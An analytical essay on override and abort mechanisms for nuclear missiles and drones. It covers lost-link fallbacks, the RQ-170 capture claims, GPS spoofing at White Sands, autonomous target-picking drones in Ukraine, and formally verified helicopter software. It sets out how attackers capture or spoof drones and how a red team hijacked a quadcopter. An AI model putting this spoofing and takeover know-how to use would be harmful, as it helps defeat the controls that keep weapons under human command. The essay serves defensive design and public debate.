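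The proposal's final safeguard was a "disable code" that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct receiver. Leaders would send it once they had irrevocably decided on nuclear war, if necessary before the launch order, so that any destruct codes the enemy had stolen would be useless. A rogue commander who had the disable code could make an unauthorised launch unstoppable, so Frankel suggested keeping it high in the chain of command.

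This is a good answer to Power, but it fails under a policy of launch on warning, in which a country fires before the incoming warheads land. Frankel argued that a destruct command would give its leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was real, and he accepted that they could not send the disable code in the meantime. During those 20 minutes, an enemy with stolen destruct codes could destroy the missiles. If the warning was real, that enemy would already be attacking and would have a strong reason to use the codes.

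The claim that national security gives no "scientific, cryptographic, or logical basis" for rejecting the scheme goes too far. The claim is strongest for a deliberate launch after leaders have made up their minds. It is weaker for launch on warning, because the receiver would have to be on in case the warning is false and off in case it is true.

Leaders might also take more risks if they thought they could undo a launch. Frankel considered a president who "plays chicken" with missiles in the air, but thought the history of the previous 40 years made this unrealistic. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign against nuclear weapons, worries that launch crews would become complacent. It raised this concern about a 2018 Air Force contract with Boeing for a new termination receiver, although the receiver was probably for test flights. Nobody has measured either effect, but if either is real, a destruct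 command would make the emergencies it is meant to deal with more common.

### Later versions of the idea

In 2001, former senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices for the missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries (Cole 2001, in *Strategic Weapons*). Nunn thought they would guard against accidental and unauthorised launches more cheaply and effectively than missile defence.

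RAND then included the idea among ten options for reducing nuclear risk. At the seminar described in Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), Mosher instead singled out sensors around missile silos, which would reassure each country that the other had not launched. Mosher's briefing put a mid-flight destruct system five to seven years away. According to Allen and Levin, American missiles still had no such system in 2024.

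Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, want the Pentagon to add a destruct command to Sentinel, its replacement for the Minuteman III missile. They propose a one-way link that would let the president abort a flight, with codes programmed immediately before launch. They say a link of about 50 bits per second would be fast enough, and at that speed a 32-bit code takes less than a second to send. The link would work for most of the flight but not during re-entry, when hot gas around the warhead blocks radio.

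Allen and Levin argue that officials have underestimated modern security. They are probably right about the radio channel, but securing it was already the easier part of the problem in 1990. Better encryption does not stop an insider from handing over a code. Creating the codes just before launch would help more, because a spy would have nothing to steal until then. However, the control centre would have to receive hundreds of new codes quickly. The proposal also depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's electronics, which an enemy with decades to prepare might try to do.

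### One code and a fleet of drones

The risk of a false stop command seems minor for a cheap drone. A force that loses one drone this way can send another and change its codes before the next mission, while a nuclear force may never get a second attempt. Drones also fly constantly, so software faults and wrong targets will give their operators far more occasions to use a stop command.

SAC's main objection to a destruct command was the risk of losing all its missiles at once, not the price of a single missile. A country with 1,000 warheads could lose one to a stolen code and still deter its enemies just as well. A drone fleet that shares a code could also be lost all at once, however little each drone costs.

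Drones are in one way more exposed than nuclear missiles, because they crash in enemy territory, where the enemy can take them apart. As an invented example, suppose 500 drones share a stop code, and on each mission there is a 1% chance that the enemy extracts it from a captured drone in time to use it. The other 499 are then at risk, which makes an average loss of about five drones per mission. This average understates the harm, because the drones would all be lost at once, perhaps during an attack that depended on them. If each drone has its own code, the enemy can use an extracted code only to stop the drone it has already captured.

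Individual codes make it slower to stop the whole fleet, which an operator might need to do if a bad software update affected every drone. Sending 500 codes six times each would take ten minutes at the 160 bits per second in Frankel's calculation. A drone link that carried 10,000 bits per second would cut that to about ten seconds. But the control station must still hold all 500 codes, and an intruder there could use them all.

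The remedies for missile codes suit drones fairly well. A station could hold codes only for the 20 or 30 drones it is flying, and a command to stop the whole fleet could require pieces of a code from two stations. Drones also have the advantage that a stop command need not destroy them. If the command makes them land on friendly ground, the force may lose a night's flying after a false activation, but crews can collect the drones in the morning.

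## What a drone does when its link is cut: the RQ-170 and the White Sands test

An enemy can jam a drone's link without knowing the secret codes that can protect it from false commands. The drone then carries out its lost-link fallback, which its operators chose before take-off. An enemy who can guess the fallback can therefore use jamming as a crude way to command the drone. Iran may have done this to an American surveillance drone, the RQ-170, in December 2011, though nobody has proved it.

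### Five possible fallbacks

Operators usually set a drone to wait before it reacts to a lost link, so that it does not abandon its mission at every brief dropout. *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, a Scientific American article by members of the White Sands team, gives the example of a drone that returns to base after 30 seconds without contact. The table compares this with the alternatives.

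| Fallback | What it protects | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | The drone and its data | The mission ends, and the drone flies a predictable route that may reveal its base |
| Loiter | The chance to regain the link and finish the mission | The drone circles within range of the jammer and of anti-aircraft guns, using up fuel |
| Land | Other aircraft and, at a well-chosen site, people on the ground | The enemy can collect the drone if it reaches the site first |
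| Continue | The mission | The operators cannot call off a mistake, such as an attack on a decoy |
| Self-destruct | Secret equipment and data | The enemy destroys a drone without having to hit it |

Designers can combine these responses, so a drone might loiter for five minutes, then fly home, and land elsewhere only if it runs short of fuel. *Case Studies in Risk for UAS* describes drones that carry a list of safe landing sites suited to the mission.

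Self-destruction is the most expensive choice, but a rough calculation with invented numbers shows when it might be worthwhile. Suppose a drone is worth 1, and its capture would cost the owner another 9 in lost secrets. Destroying the drone always costs 1. Sparing it costs 10 if the enemy captures it and nothing if it gets home, so self-destruction makes sense only when the chance of capture is above 10%. That may be true deep in enemy territory but is unlikely near the drone's own base.

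Total losses also depend on how often the enemy cuts the link. If accidental faults cut it on one mission in 100, an owner whose drones always self-destruct when the link is cut loses one aircraft per 100 missions. If a jammer cuts the link on half of all missions, the owner loses 50.

Returning home has a different weakness, because the drone has to know where it is and its software has to work. In August 2010, a software problem cut the link to a US Navy Fire Scout, a helicopter drone weighing 1,429 kilograms. The drone also failed to return to base as instructed and flew into the restricted airspace around Washington, D.C. Its operators restored the link after 30 minutes and regained control.

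A worse accident happened in South Korea in May 2012, when a Camcopter drone crashed into its control station, killing an engineer and wounding two operators. According to Scientific American, North Korean jamming of satellite navigation most likely began the chain of events, which also included mistakes by the operators.

### The drone that Iran displayed

On 4 December 2011, Iran claimed to have shot down an RQ-170, a bat-winged stealth aircraft. Four days later, Iranian television showed an almost intact airframe that closely resembled one, according to AIN's *Iran Claims Shootdown of Stealthy U.S. Drone* (2011). The left wing was dented, and anti-American banners hid the underside. According to the Associated Press, President Obama then said that the United States had asked for the drone back, so there is little reason to doubt that Iran had the real aircraft.

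US officials blamed a malfunction. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan suggested that the aircraft might be a US reconnaissance drone that its operators had "lost control" of during a mission over western Afghanistan (ISAF Joint Command, *ISAF releases statement on missing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, 2011). A Pentagon spokesman said the next day that there was no indication of hostile activity, and a senior military official ruled out any sign of jamming or cyberattack (ABC News, *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran*, 2011). Officials soon added that the drone had been working for the CIA and that they were unsure exactly where it had been flying, so the first official account was incomplete at best (Martinez, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*, 2011).

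The claim of an electronic capture comes mainly from the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The unnamed engineer, who was reportedly studying the captured drone, said that Iranian specialists had jammed its communications, forced it onto autopilot, and then sent false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. On this account, they did not need to break the command codes. The engineer also said that the landing damaged the drone's underside because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres.

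This story is coherent, but nobody has confirmed it. Its explanation of the damage adds little support, because someone working on the drone would have seen the damage before explaining it. Iran also first claimed to have shot the drone down, which fits neither the engineer's account nor the condition of the aircraft. Goldsmith, a law professor, doubted the story and cited an unnamed US official who called it "ludicrous". A later review, *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms*, calls the circumstances "unverified and controversial".

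The strongest point in Iran's favour is that US officials did not explain how such a sophisticated aircraft came down in one piece. But before Iran displayed it, the official who spoke to ABC News had said it might be largely intact, depending on its glide path, so an intact airframe is compatible with a malfunction. The engineer's claim remains unproven, and both governments had reasons to mislead, since Iran wanted a victory and the United States would not have wanted to reveal a weakness.

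### The test at White Sands

The loss prompted researchers at the University of Texas, led by Todd Humphreys, to investigate whether someone could use false GPS signals to take control of a drone in flight. They tried it on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test.

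The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone of a type used by police. It was about five feet long and weighed about ten pounds. Its navigation software combined civilian GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer (an electronic compass) and motion sensors. The drone hovered at about 60 feet while the team transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

The drone's receiver accepted the false signals, which indicated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot steered it down toward the ground. *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), from WNCG, a University of Texas research group, reports that a safety pilot took manual control just before impact. The abstract of the team's later paper, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), says instead that the navigation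 errors caused a crash. The two may refer to different flights, or the abstract may leave out the rescue, but in either case the autopilot could not have saved the aircraft.

The drone measured its height directly with an altimeter rather than GPS, but false GPS signals still forced it down because its software used vertical speed from GPS to predict its height. A second sensor is therefore weak protection if the software mixes that sensor's readings with data from a source that an enemy controls.

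In the White Sands test, the safety pilot could take over because the team attacked only the drone's navigation and did not jam its command link. The Iranian engineer described an attack on both, which would have prevented a takeover.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, reports that the Hornet Mini had a mode for flying without GPS, but that the mode was off because the test needed a drone that relied on GPS. Shepard and colleagues describe the aircraft as "stock", with no special alterations. Both accounts can be true if the operator has to switch the mode on. The test shows that a drone relying on civilian GPS is vulnerable, but not how a Hornet Mini would have fared with the mode on. Even then, the drone would have had to detect that its apparently healthy GPS signal was false.

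### What an attacker needs

Kerns and colleagues consider a drone captured when the attacker can eventually dictate its estimates of position and velocity. The attack can be overt or covert, and a covert one must avoid detection by both the receiver and navigation software that can draw on other sensors. They found through analysis that a captured drone could fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm, but in the field test they achieved only "rudimentary control".

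Taking full control of a drone is much harder than making it crash. According to Shepard and colleagues, the attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, and also needs a model of how the autopilot responds and an estimate of its intended path. At White Sands, the team had a hovering target and a safety pilot, and claimed only short-term control.

A lost-link fallback makes one of these conditions easier to meet, because a drone that always flies straight home after losing contact follows a path an enemy can predict. Operators could vary the route between missions, but the drone would still have to end up somewhere friendly.

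### Why the test does not explain the RQ-170

In 2012 civilian GPS had no authentication, but military GPS is encrypted. The Texas researchers found Iran's claim hard to believe because the RQ-170 probably had access to the military signals, which Shepard and colleagues say would be "incredibly difficult to spoof".

Some experts conjectured that Iran might have got around the encryption by jamming the military GPS signals, which made the RQ-170 switch to civilian GPS, and then spoofing the civilian signals. This would work only if the designers had programmed the drone to switch, and no public evidence shows that they had. Fox News reported that the drone had only a civilian GPS system, which conflicts with what the Texas team thought likely.

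In the same report, Humphreys suggested that simple jamming might have sent the drone into its landing mode. If so, the fallback alone would have let Iran capture the aircraft without forging a navigation signal, and the encryption would not have mattered. This is also conjecture, but it requires less of the attacker than the engineer's account.

The RQ-170 may not have relied on GPS alone. IEEE Spectrum's interview with Humphreys quotes a statement that some unmanned aircraft have radio links and backup inertial systems for navigation. To judge the Iranian claim, an outsider would need to know which navigation sources the RQ-170 used, what made it switch between them and what it did after losing its link. The test on a small hovering helicopter in New Mexico does not show any of this. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing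 of UAV* describes the fear of spoofing as "underscored — but not proven" by the loss in Iran.

### Navigation that does not trust satellites alone

Humphreys (2012) told Congress, in *Taking It to the House*, that there was no quick, easy and cheap fix for civilian GPS spoofing and that even the best defences were not foolproof. He recommended requiring non-recreational civilian drones weighing more than 18 pounds to have spoof-resistant navigation, meaning a system that could withstand or at least detect a set of standard attacks in a laboratory. The threshold would have exempted the ten-pound Hornet Mini.

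He also wanted civilian signals to carry a cryptographic signature. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a service of this kind, which lets a suitable receiver check that navigation messages are genuine. A drone still needs another way to find its position when an enemy jams the signals.

Inertial navigation is one such way. Software adds up the drone's measured movements from a known starting point, so an enemy has no signal to jam, but small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared in measured acceleration, about a ten-thousandth of gravity's acceleration, puts the estimated position off by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. That accuracy may be good enough to leave a jammed area but not to land on a runway.

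The drone can also use its inertial position to check GPS. If the two suddenly differ by a kilometre, the software can reject the satellite signal. A false signal that shifts the position gradually is harder to detect, because the software has to allow for inertial drift. Other measurements, such as terrain height or landmarks seen by a camera, can correct the drift. However, clouds and darkness can prevent an ordinary camera from seeing landmarks, and open water has few of them.

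Cameras can be deceived too. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) reports an attack on the visual tracking of three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1. The attack drew drones close enough to catch with a net gun or made them crash. Following a target differs from navigating by landmarks, so the result does not show that visual navigation would fail in the same way, but it is a good reason to test a camera-based fallback against deliberate deception as well as bad weather.

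Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025) write in *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* that the success of a drone's mission depends on dealing effectively with electronic attack. Designers can respond by building drones that need no link, like those flown at Zaporizhzhia in 2026, but most operators still want to be able to intervene.

### How much a fallback should be allowed to do

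A lost-link fallback is in effect an override that jamming alone can trigger. In the formula from the first section, the expected harm from false activations is *a·K*, where *a* is the chance of a false activation and *K* is the harm it does. Authentication can reduce *a* for an ordinary command but not for a fallback, because the trigger is the absence of a signal. Better radios and longer waiting times help with brief interruptions, but an enemy can keep jamming. The designer therefore has to reduce *K* by limiting what the fallback can do.

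A drone that loses its link should start with actions that its operators can reverse. Loitering briefly or flying towards friendly territory leaves them a chance to recover the aircraft, whereas landing in enemy territory may not. A boat can stop, as US Navy drone boats did in 2025 when they rejected inputs, but most aircraft have to keep flying. An armed drone should not gain permission to attack just because its link has failed. Otherwise, an enemy could remove the need for human approval by jamming the link.

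The drone should also keep listening for authenticated commands after the fallback begins. The Fire Scout's fallback failed, but its operators recovered the aircraft because they could retake control once the link returned.

Self-destruction needs the tightest limits. A designer might allow it only if the link has been dead for a long time, the drone cannot reach friendly territory, and satellite and inertial navigation agree that it is over enemy ground. Requiring this agreement makes it harder for a spoofer to trick a drone into destroying itself on its way home, but the drone may then fail to self-destruct when the enemy has jammed GPS.

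Erasing the drone's data is less drastic than destroying the drone. If erasure reduced the harm from losing the drone's secrets from 9 to 2 in the earlier example, self-destruction would be worthwhile only if the chance of capture were above one in three, instead of one in ten. The drone can still fly home after a false alarm, provided it keeps the data it needs to navigate and recognise its operators. But erasing data does not hide the airframe's design, so the owner of a stealth aircraft may still have reason to destroy it.

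## Drones that fly with no link to an operator: Zaporizhzhia, 2026

Some attack drones in Ukraine now fly with no link to an operator. On 6 July 2026, about six Russian drones flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia without antennas for reaching an operator, so the Ukrainians had no command link to jam and the Russians could not call the drones back. One exploded beside an apartment building and killed three civilians.

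### How jamming led to drones that choose targets

Russian and Ukrainian jamming stops many radio-controlled drones from reaching a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The pilot of such a drone steers it by watching its video and can turn it away from a bystander until impact, but only if the link holds.

Russia was the first to replace radio links with cables on a large scale. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries commands and video, and an enemy cannot jam this link. The pilot can abort until impact, and an intruder would need physical access to the fibre to forge a command. The fibre therefore comes closer than any radio link to an override that only the right people can use. However, the drone has to carry all of the fibre, which limits its range and payload, and the fibre can snag or break.

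Last-stretch guidance, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, lets a drone finish its attack after losing its link to the operator. The operator finds and marks a target in the video, and software then steers the drone into it. RBC-Ukraine reports that the TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, does this over the final 400 to 500 metres. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that distance in 14 to 18 seconds.

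Such guidance seems to make drones much more accurate. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, which found that it raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. CSIS relied on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, who may overstate how well their own equipment works. The Fourth Law claims a smaller improvement of two to five times.

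The next step is to let software find the target as well. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites an analyst who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets. An operator with a working link could still intervene but could hardly check hundreds of drones at once, and the drones at Zaporizhzhia had no link.

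| Type of control | Who picks the target | Who can abort, and until when |
|---|---|---|
| Radio piloting | The pilot | The pilot, until impact or loss of the link |
| Fibre-optic piloting | The pilot | The pilot, until impact unless the cable breaks |
| Last-stretch guidance | The operator | The operator, if the design allows it, until impact or loss of the link |
| Software search with no link | Software, in an area that people chose | Nobody after launch |

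### The strike of 6 July

That evening the regional administration announced that a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station, killing two people and wounding nine, including an eight-year-old boy. A third victim died later. The administration did not mention autonomy in its statement, as reported in RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026).

The New York Times investigation, published on 24 August, relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises how they believe the drone worked. Operators programmed it to fly to the petrol station, and it compared its camera's view with stored images of the terrain to stay on course. As it approached, its software looked for a type of object it had learned to recognise, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering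 there.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia builds in large numbers. Investigators found that it carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that sells for as little as $249. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images and the code for recognising targets.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering, but a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. The code is evidence that this drone did more than that, since a drone that only had to reach a set point would not need to recognise propane tanks. The Jetson computer is much weaker evidence. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues that a drone flying to fixed coordinates would have no use for a Jetson, but another Russian drone, the V2U, uses the same computer to navigate by comparing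 camera images with stored terrain.

The code shows the drone's capabilities, but investigators had to infer how it behaved on this flight. A record of the software's decisions would show what it did, but the published accounts mention none. The propane tanks are a likely target because they match the code and stood at the petrol station. However, the drone hit something else, so the impact cannot confirm that the software chose them.

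The computers that reporters photographed came from two other drones, which had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. The public depends on Ukrainian officials, who are experienced but not neutral, for information about what the fatal drone contained. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, though Rzeczpospolita reports that her judgement depends on the investigators' findings being right. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed those findings.

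Earlier sightings support the Ukrainian account. On 3 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya that had struck a Ukrainian facility with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units had shot down similar drones in late June and said that Russia usually launched up to ten at a time. The article also promotes the interceptors the units used, but it appeared more than six weeks before the New York Times investigation. The fatal drone very likely flew without a pilot, and its software was probably choosing the final target.

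People still made the most important choice, to attack a petrol station in a city. According to the acting mayor, Russian drones hit petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. An override might not have saved anyone on 6 July, because it protects civilians only if the person who can use it wants to protect them.

### The reported test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have used such weapons first. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* places the attack near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones searched for targets without a connection or a video feed. The claim that they hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck" is based on pictures from piloted drones that flew over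 later.

The story depends on one man, Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will. Pictures taken afterwards can show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not what the software recognised or whether anyone was trying to surrender. Kokhanovskyy has some credibility because he admitted to something that Ukraine officially forbids and claimed only a small result.

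According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, his company has not repeated the trial. One academic concluded that the trial must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop, but Ukraine's ban could equally explain why it happened only once. Officials at the same press event said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

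CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as still an aspiration. A single test in 2024 fits that description, but Ukraine has since gone further. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces had recently tried a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza says nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

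### Ukraine's figures and trials of September 2026

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The statement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, gives no totals, so the rise could be from 50 strikes to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. It also does not separate the effect of better guidance from that of greater use.

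The ministry and Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology, had tested modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits in three attempts.

Three attempts are too few to show much about reliability. If the attempts are independent, a module that hits 50% of the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 30% of the time still has about a 22% chance. The published criteria also cover only hits, with no test of whether the drone leaves a civilian car alone or obeys an order to abort in the last 500 metres.

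Officials described the human role differently. The ministry's statement says that a human still decides to carry out a strike. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports that a human decides to "employ" the AI, and RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that troops will decide whether to use the function on particular missions. All three descriptions fit a person who marks one vehicle. Only the second and third fit someone who switches on a search mode, launches the drone and may never see what it hits.

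### What removing the receiver costs

An attacker cannot send forged commands to a drone without a receiver, and the drone has no control link to jam. But nobody can recall it if a bus stops beside its target. In the formula from the first section, *a* (the chance of a false activation) and *s* (the chance that the override works when needed) are both zero.

This decision is separate from letting software pick the target, because a person can also choose a fixed target for a drone with no link. The table uses invented numbers to separate the two. *H*, the harm a successful override prevents, is 100, and *K*, the harm from a false activation, is 50.

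| Design | *m* | *s* | *a* | Harm the override fails to prevent | Harm from false activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks target, receiver fitted | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Person picks target, no receiver | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Software picks target, no receiver | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Removing the receiver adds only 0.2 to the expected harm. Letting the software choose the target adds 4.0, because it makes more mistakes that someone would want to stop (*m* rises from 0.01 to 0.05). If heavy jamming reduced *s* to 0.05 in the first row, that row's total would be 1.05, and removing the receiver would make the drone slightly safer. Jamming can therefore justify removing the link, but it does not by itself justify letting the drone pick its own targets.

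A drone without a receiver is still vulnerable to interference because it relies on its camera. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If this works, the drone may crash harmlessly or turn towards something else that resembles a tank, and nobody can correct it.

### Limits set before launch

If nobody can intervene during the flight, the operators can only set limits beforehand, such as the area in which the software may attack. Kokhanovskyy described such a limit when he said that everything the drones found "in this particular area" would die. An area limit may protect civilians reasonably well on a stretch of front they have left, but it does not protect wounded or surrendering soldiers. It gives civilians very little protection in a city. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a narrowly defined destination, and the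 people it killed were close to that destination. An area limit also restricts only where the software may choose a target, so a drone can still crash into a building on the way.

Limits on target type depend on what the software can recognise and what its owners choose to attack. Software that looks only for armoured vehicles is far less dangerous to civilians than software that attacks anything that moves. But recognising a propane tank does not show whether a family is standing behind the next wall. The target limit may have worked as the Russians intended on 6 July.

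A time limit reduces the chance that the situation changes after launch. Zaporizhzhia is about 14 kilometres from the front, a flight of more than eight minutes at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour. If there is a 2% chance each minute that civilians arrive at an empty target, the chance that they arrive is about 0.6% over the 18 seconds of last-stretch guidance, about 16% over eight and a half minutes, and about 70% over an hour of circling. The 2% rate is invented, but the example shows why a short flight towards a place that someone has just checked is much safer than a long search.

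Self-deactivation enforces the time limit. If the drone has found no target when its time runs out, it disarms its warhead and comes down. This could prevent a late attack, and it should leave fewer live warheads on the ground. It cannot protect civilians who appear within the time limit.

Designers could also program the drone to abort if its camera detects people near the target. That would replace some of the operator's judgement, but the camera cannot see people indoors or behind a wall, and an enemy could protect a real target with a few mannequins. The people who died in Zaporizhzhia were beside a building that the drone was steering to avoid, so a check for people around the propane tanks might have missed them.

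### An abort link that only receives

A drone could instead carry a small receiver for an authenticated stop command and no transmitter. It would give off no signal for the enemy to trace, and its operators would transmit only when they wanted to abort. Frankel proposed a similar destruct system for nuclear missiles, with a separate code for each warhead.

If the drone receives no signal, it should continue within its existing limits. Jamming could then block an abort command but not trigger an abort, so it would give the enemy no advantage they wouldn't already have against a drone with no receiver.

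The harder problem is knowing when to send the abort command, because the drone sends back no video. Its operators might still learn that they had loaded the wrong coordinates or that a ceasefire had begun. A second drone watching the target could warn them about civilians, but it would need its own link. Without such a warning, they would not know to abort if there were a bus at the target.

Suppose that software picks the target, as in the table's last row, that someone notices the trouble in time 20% of the time, and that the stop command then gets through heavy jamming 5% of the time. Then *s* is only 0.01. The receiver would still prevent 0.05 of harm per mission, so it would be worth fitting if the chance of a false activation were below 0.001, which seems achievable with separate codes. A false stop command would also usually lose no more than a cheap drone, which would make *K* smaller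 than 50. This abort link would be a weak override, but probably better than none.

### Why militaries accept the trade

The strongest military argument for drones with no link is that a drone needing constant contact may never reach its target. A drone with no link also does not reveal where its operator is. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and its leaders see drones as a possible remedy, according to OSW (2025). Software that finds its own targets would let a few people send out many more drones than they could steer.

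Speed matters too. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* notes that a person can deal with only so many targets a minute, while an attacker can send more drones than any manual defence can handle. In Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), cybersecurity strategist Matthew Rosenquist accepts autonomous weapons as a way to protect troops and hit military targets more accurately, provided that strict rules forbid their use against civilians.

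Much of this supports last-stretch guidance more than it supports letting software choose targets. Hit rates rose to 70–80% with drones whose operators had picked the target. Defence Blog's example is an interceptor, for which a person still selects the incoming drone and authorises the attack. The shortage of soldiers and the distance to targets are better arguments for software that searches alone. A fibre cannot stretch 100 miles, and jamming may cut a radio link long before a target comes into view. But a soldier can also choose a fixed target from recent pictures and send a drone that has no link.

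In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, written just before treaty talks in Geneva, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) objects that once the link is gone, people's responsibility can rest only on what they did before launch. They chose a category of target but never saw the specific object or the people around it. Without a video feed, nobody can check afterwards what was in the drone's view. Small Wars Journal adds that missing logs and video make violations harder to prove and easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine the code only because the Russians had left it unencrypted, and they could easily encrypt it in future.

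The lack of a link also makes it harder for the force using the drones to correct their mistakes. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said the Russians were looking for the system's errors to fix them. But the drones send back no pictures, so their makers have to learn about failures from other drones, intercepted messages or the news. Six drones carrying the same software may all make the same mistake, and engineers can correct it only in the next wave.

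## Keeping control of a helicopter whose computer has been taken over: the Little Bird tests

Removing the receiver protects a drone from forged commands, but its operators then cannot correct it in flight. The alternative is to keep the link and protect the operator's commands from everything else running on board. Engineers tried this on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot, 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In February 2017 it flew around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious software attacked its mission computer from inside. The attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

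The tests dealt with a weakness that many overrides share. An operator's command usually reaches a robot through the robot's own computer, which decrypts the message, checks it and passes it to the motors. An intruder who controls that computer can discard a stop command and report that the robot obeyed. Encrypting the link does not help, because the compromised computer decrypts the messages and may also hold the keys. A second override that runs through the same computer fails along with the first.

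### The aircraft before the redesign

The flight was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its air team included Boeing, the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian research group Trustworthy Systems. They worked on the Little Bird and on a small quadcopter with a similar layout. Another team worked on ground vehicles, and a red team led by Draper Laboratory attacked both teams' systems.

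The red team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team found serious vulnerabilities in all the vehicles. The team compromised the Little Bird within an hour through configuration and memory faults involving third-party components, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

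They did the same to the quadcopter while it was flying. They connected to it, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and her co-authors suspect that the manufacturer had cared more about ensuring someone could always control the aircraft than about keeping strangers out, which would mean it had reduced missed activations by accepting a high risk of false ones.

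### Dividing the mission computer

The Little Bird has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The original mission software was a single 87,000-line application running on Linux, so a flaw in the camera code could expose the operator's commands.

The team put a small kernel called seL4 underneath it. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to the computer's memory and processor. Engineers can configure seL4 as a separation kernel, which divides a computer into partitions that can communicate only through channels the designers have allowed. Each program holds "capabilities", which specify the objects it may use, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and what it may do with them. If the camera software has no capability for the memory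 that holds the keys, an intruder who controls that software cannot read them.

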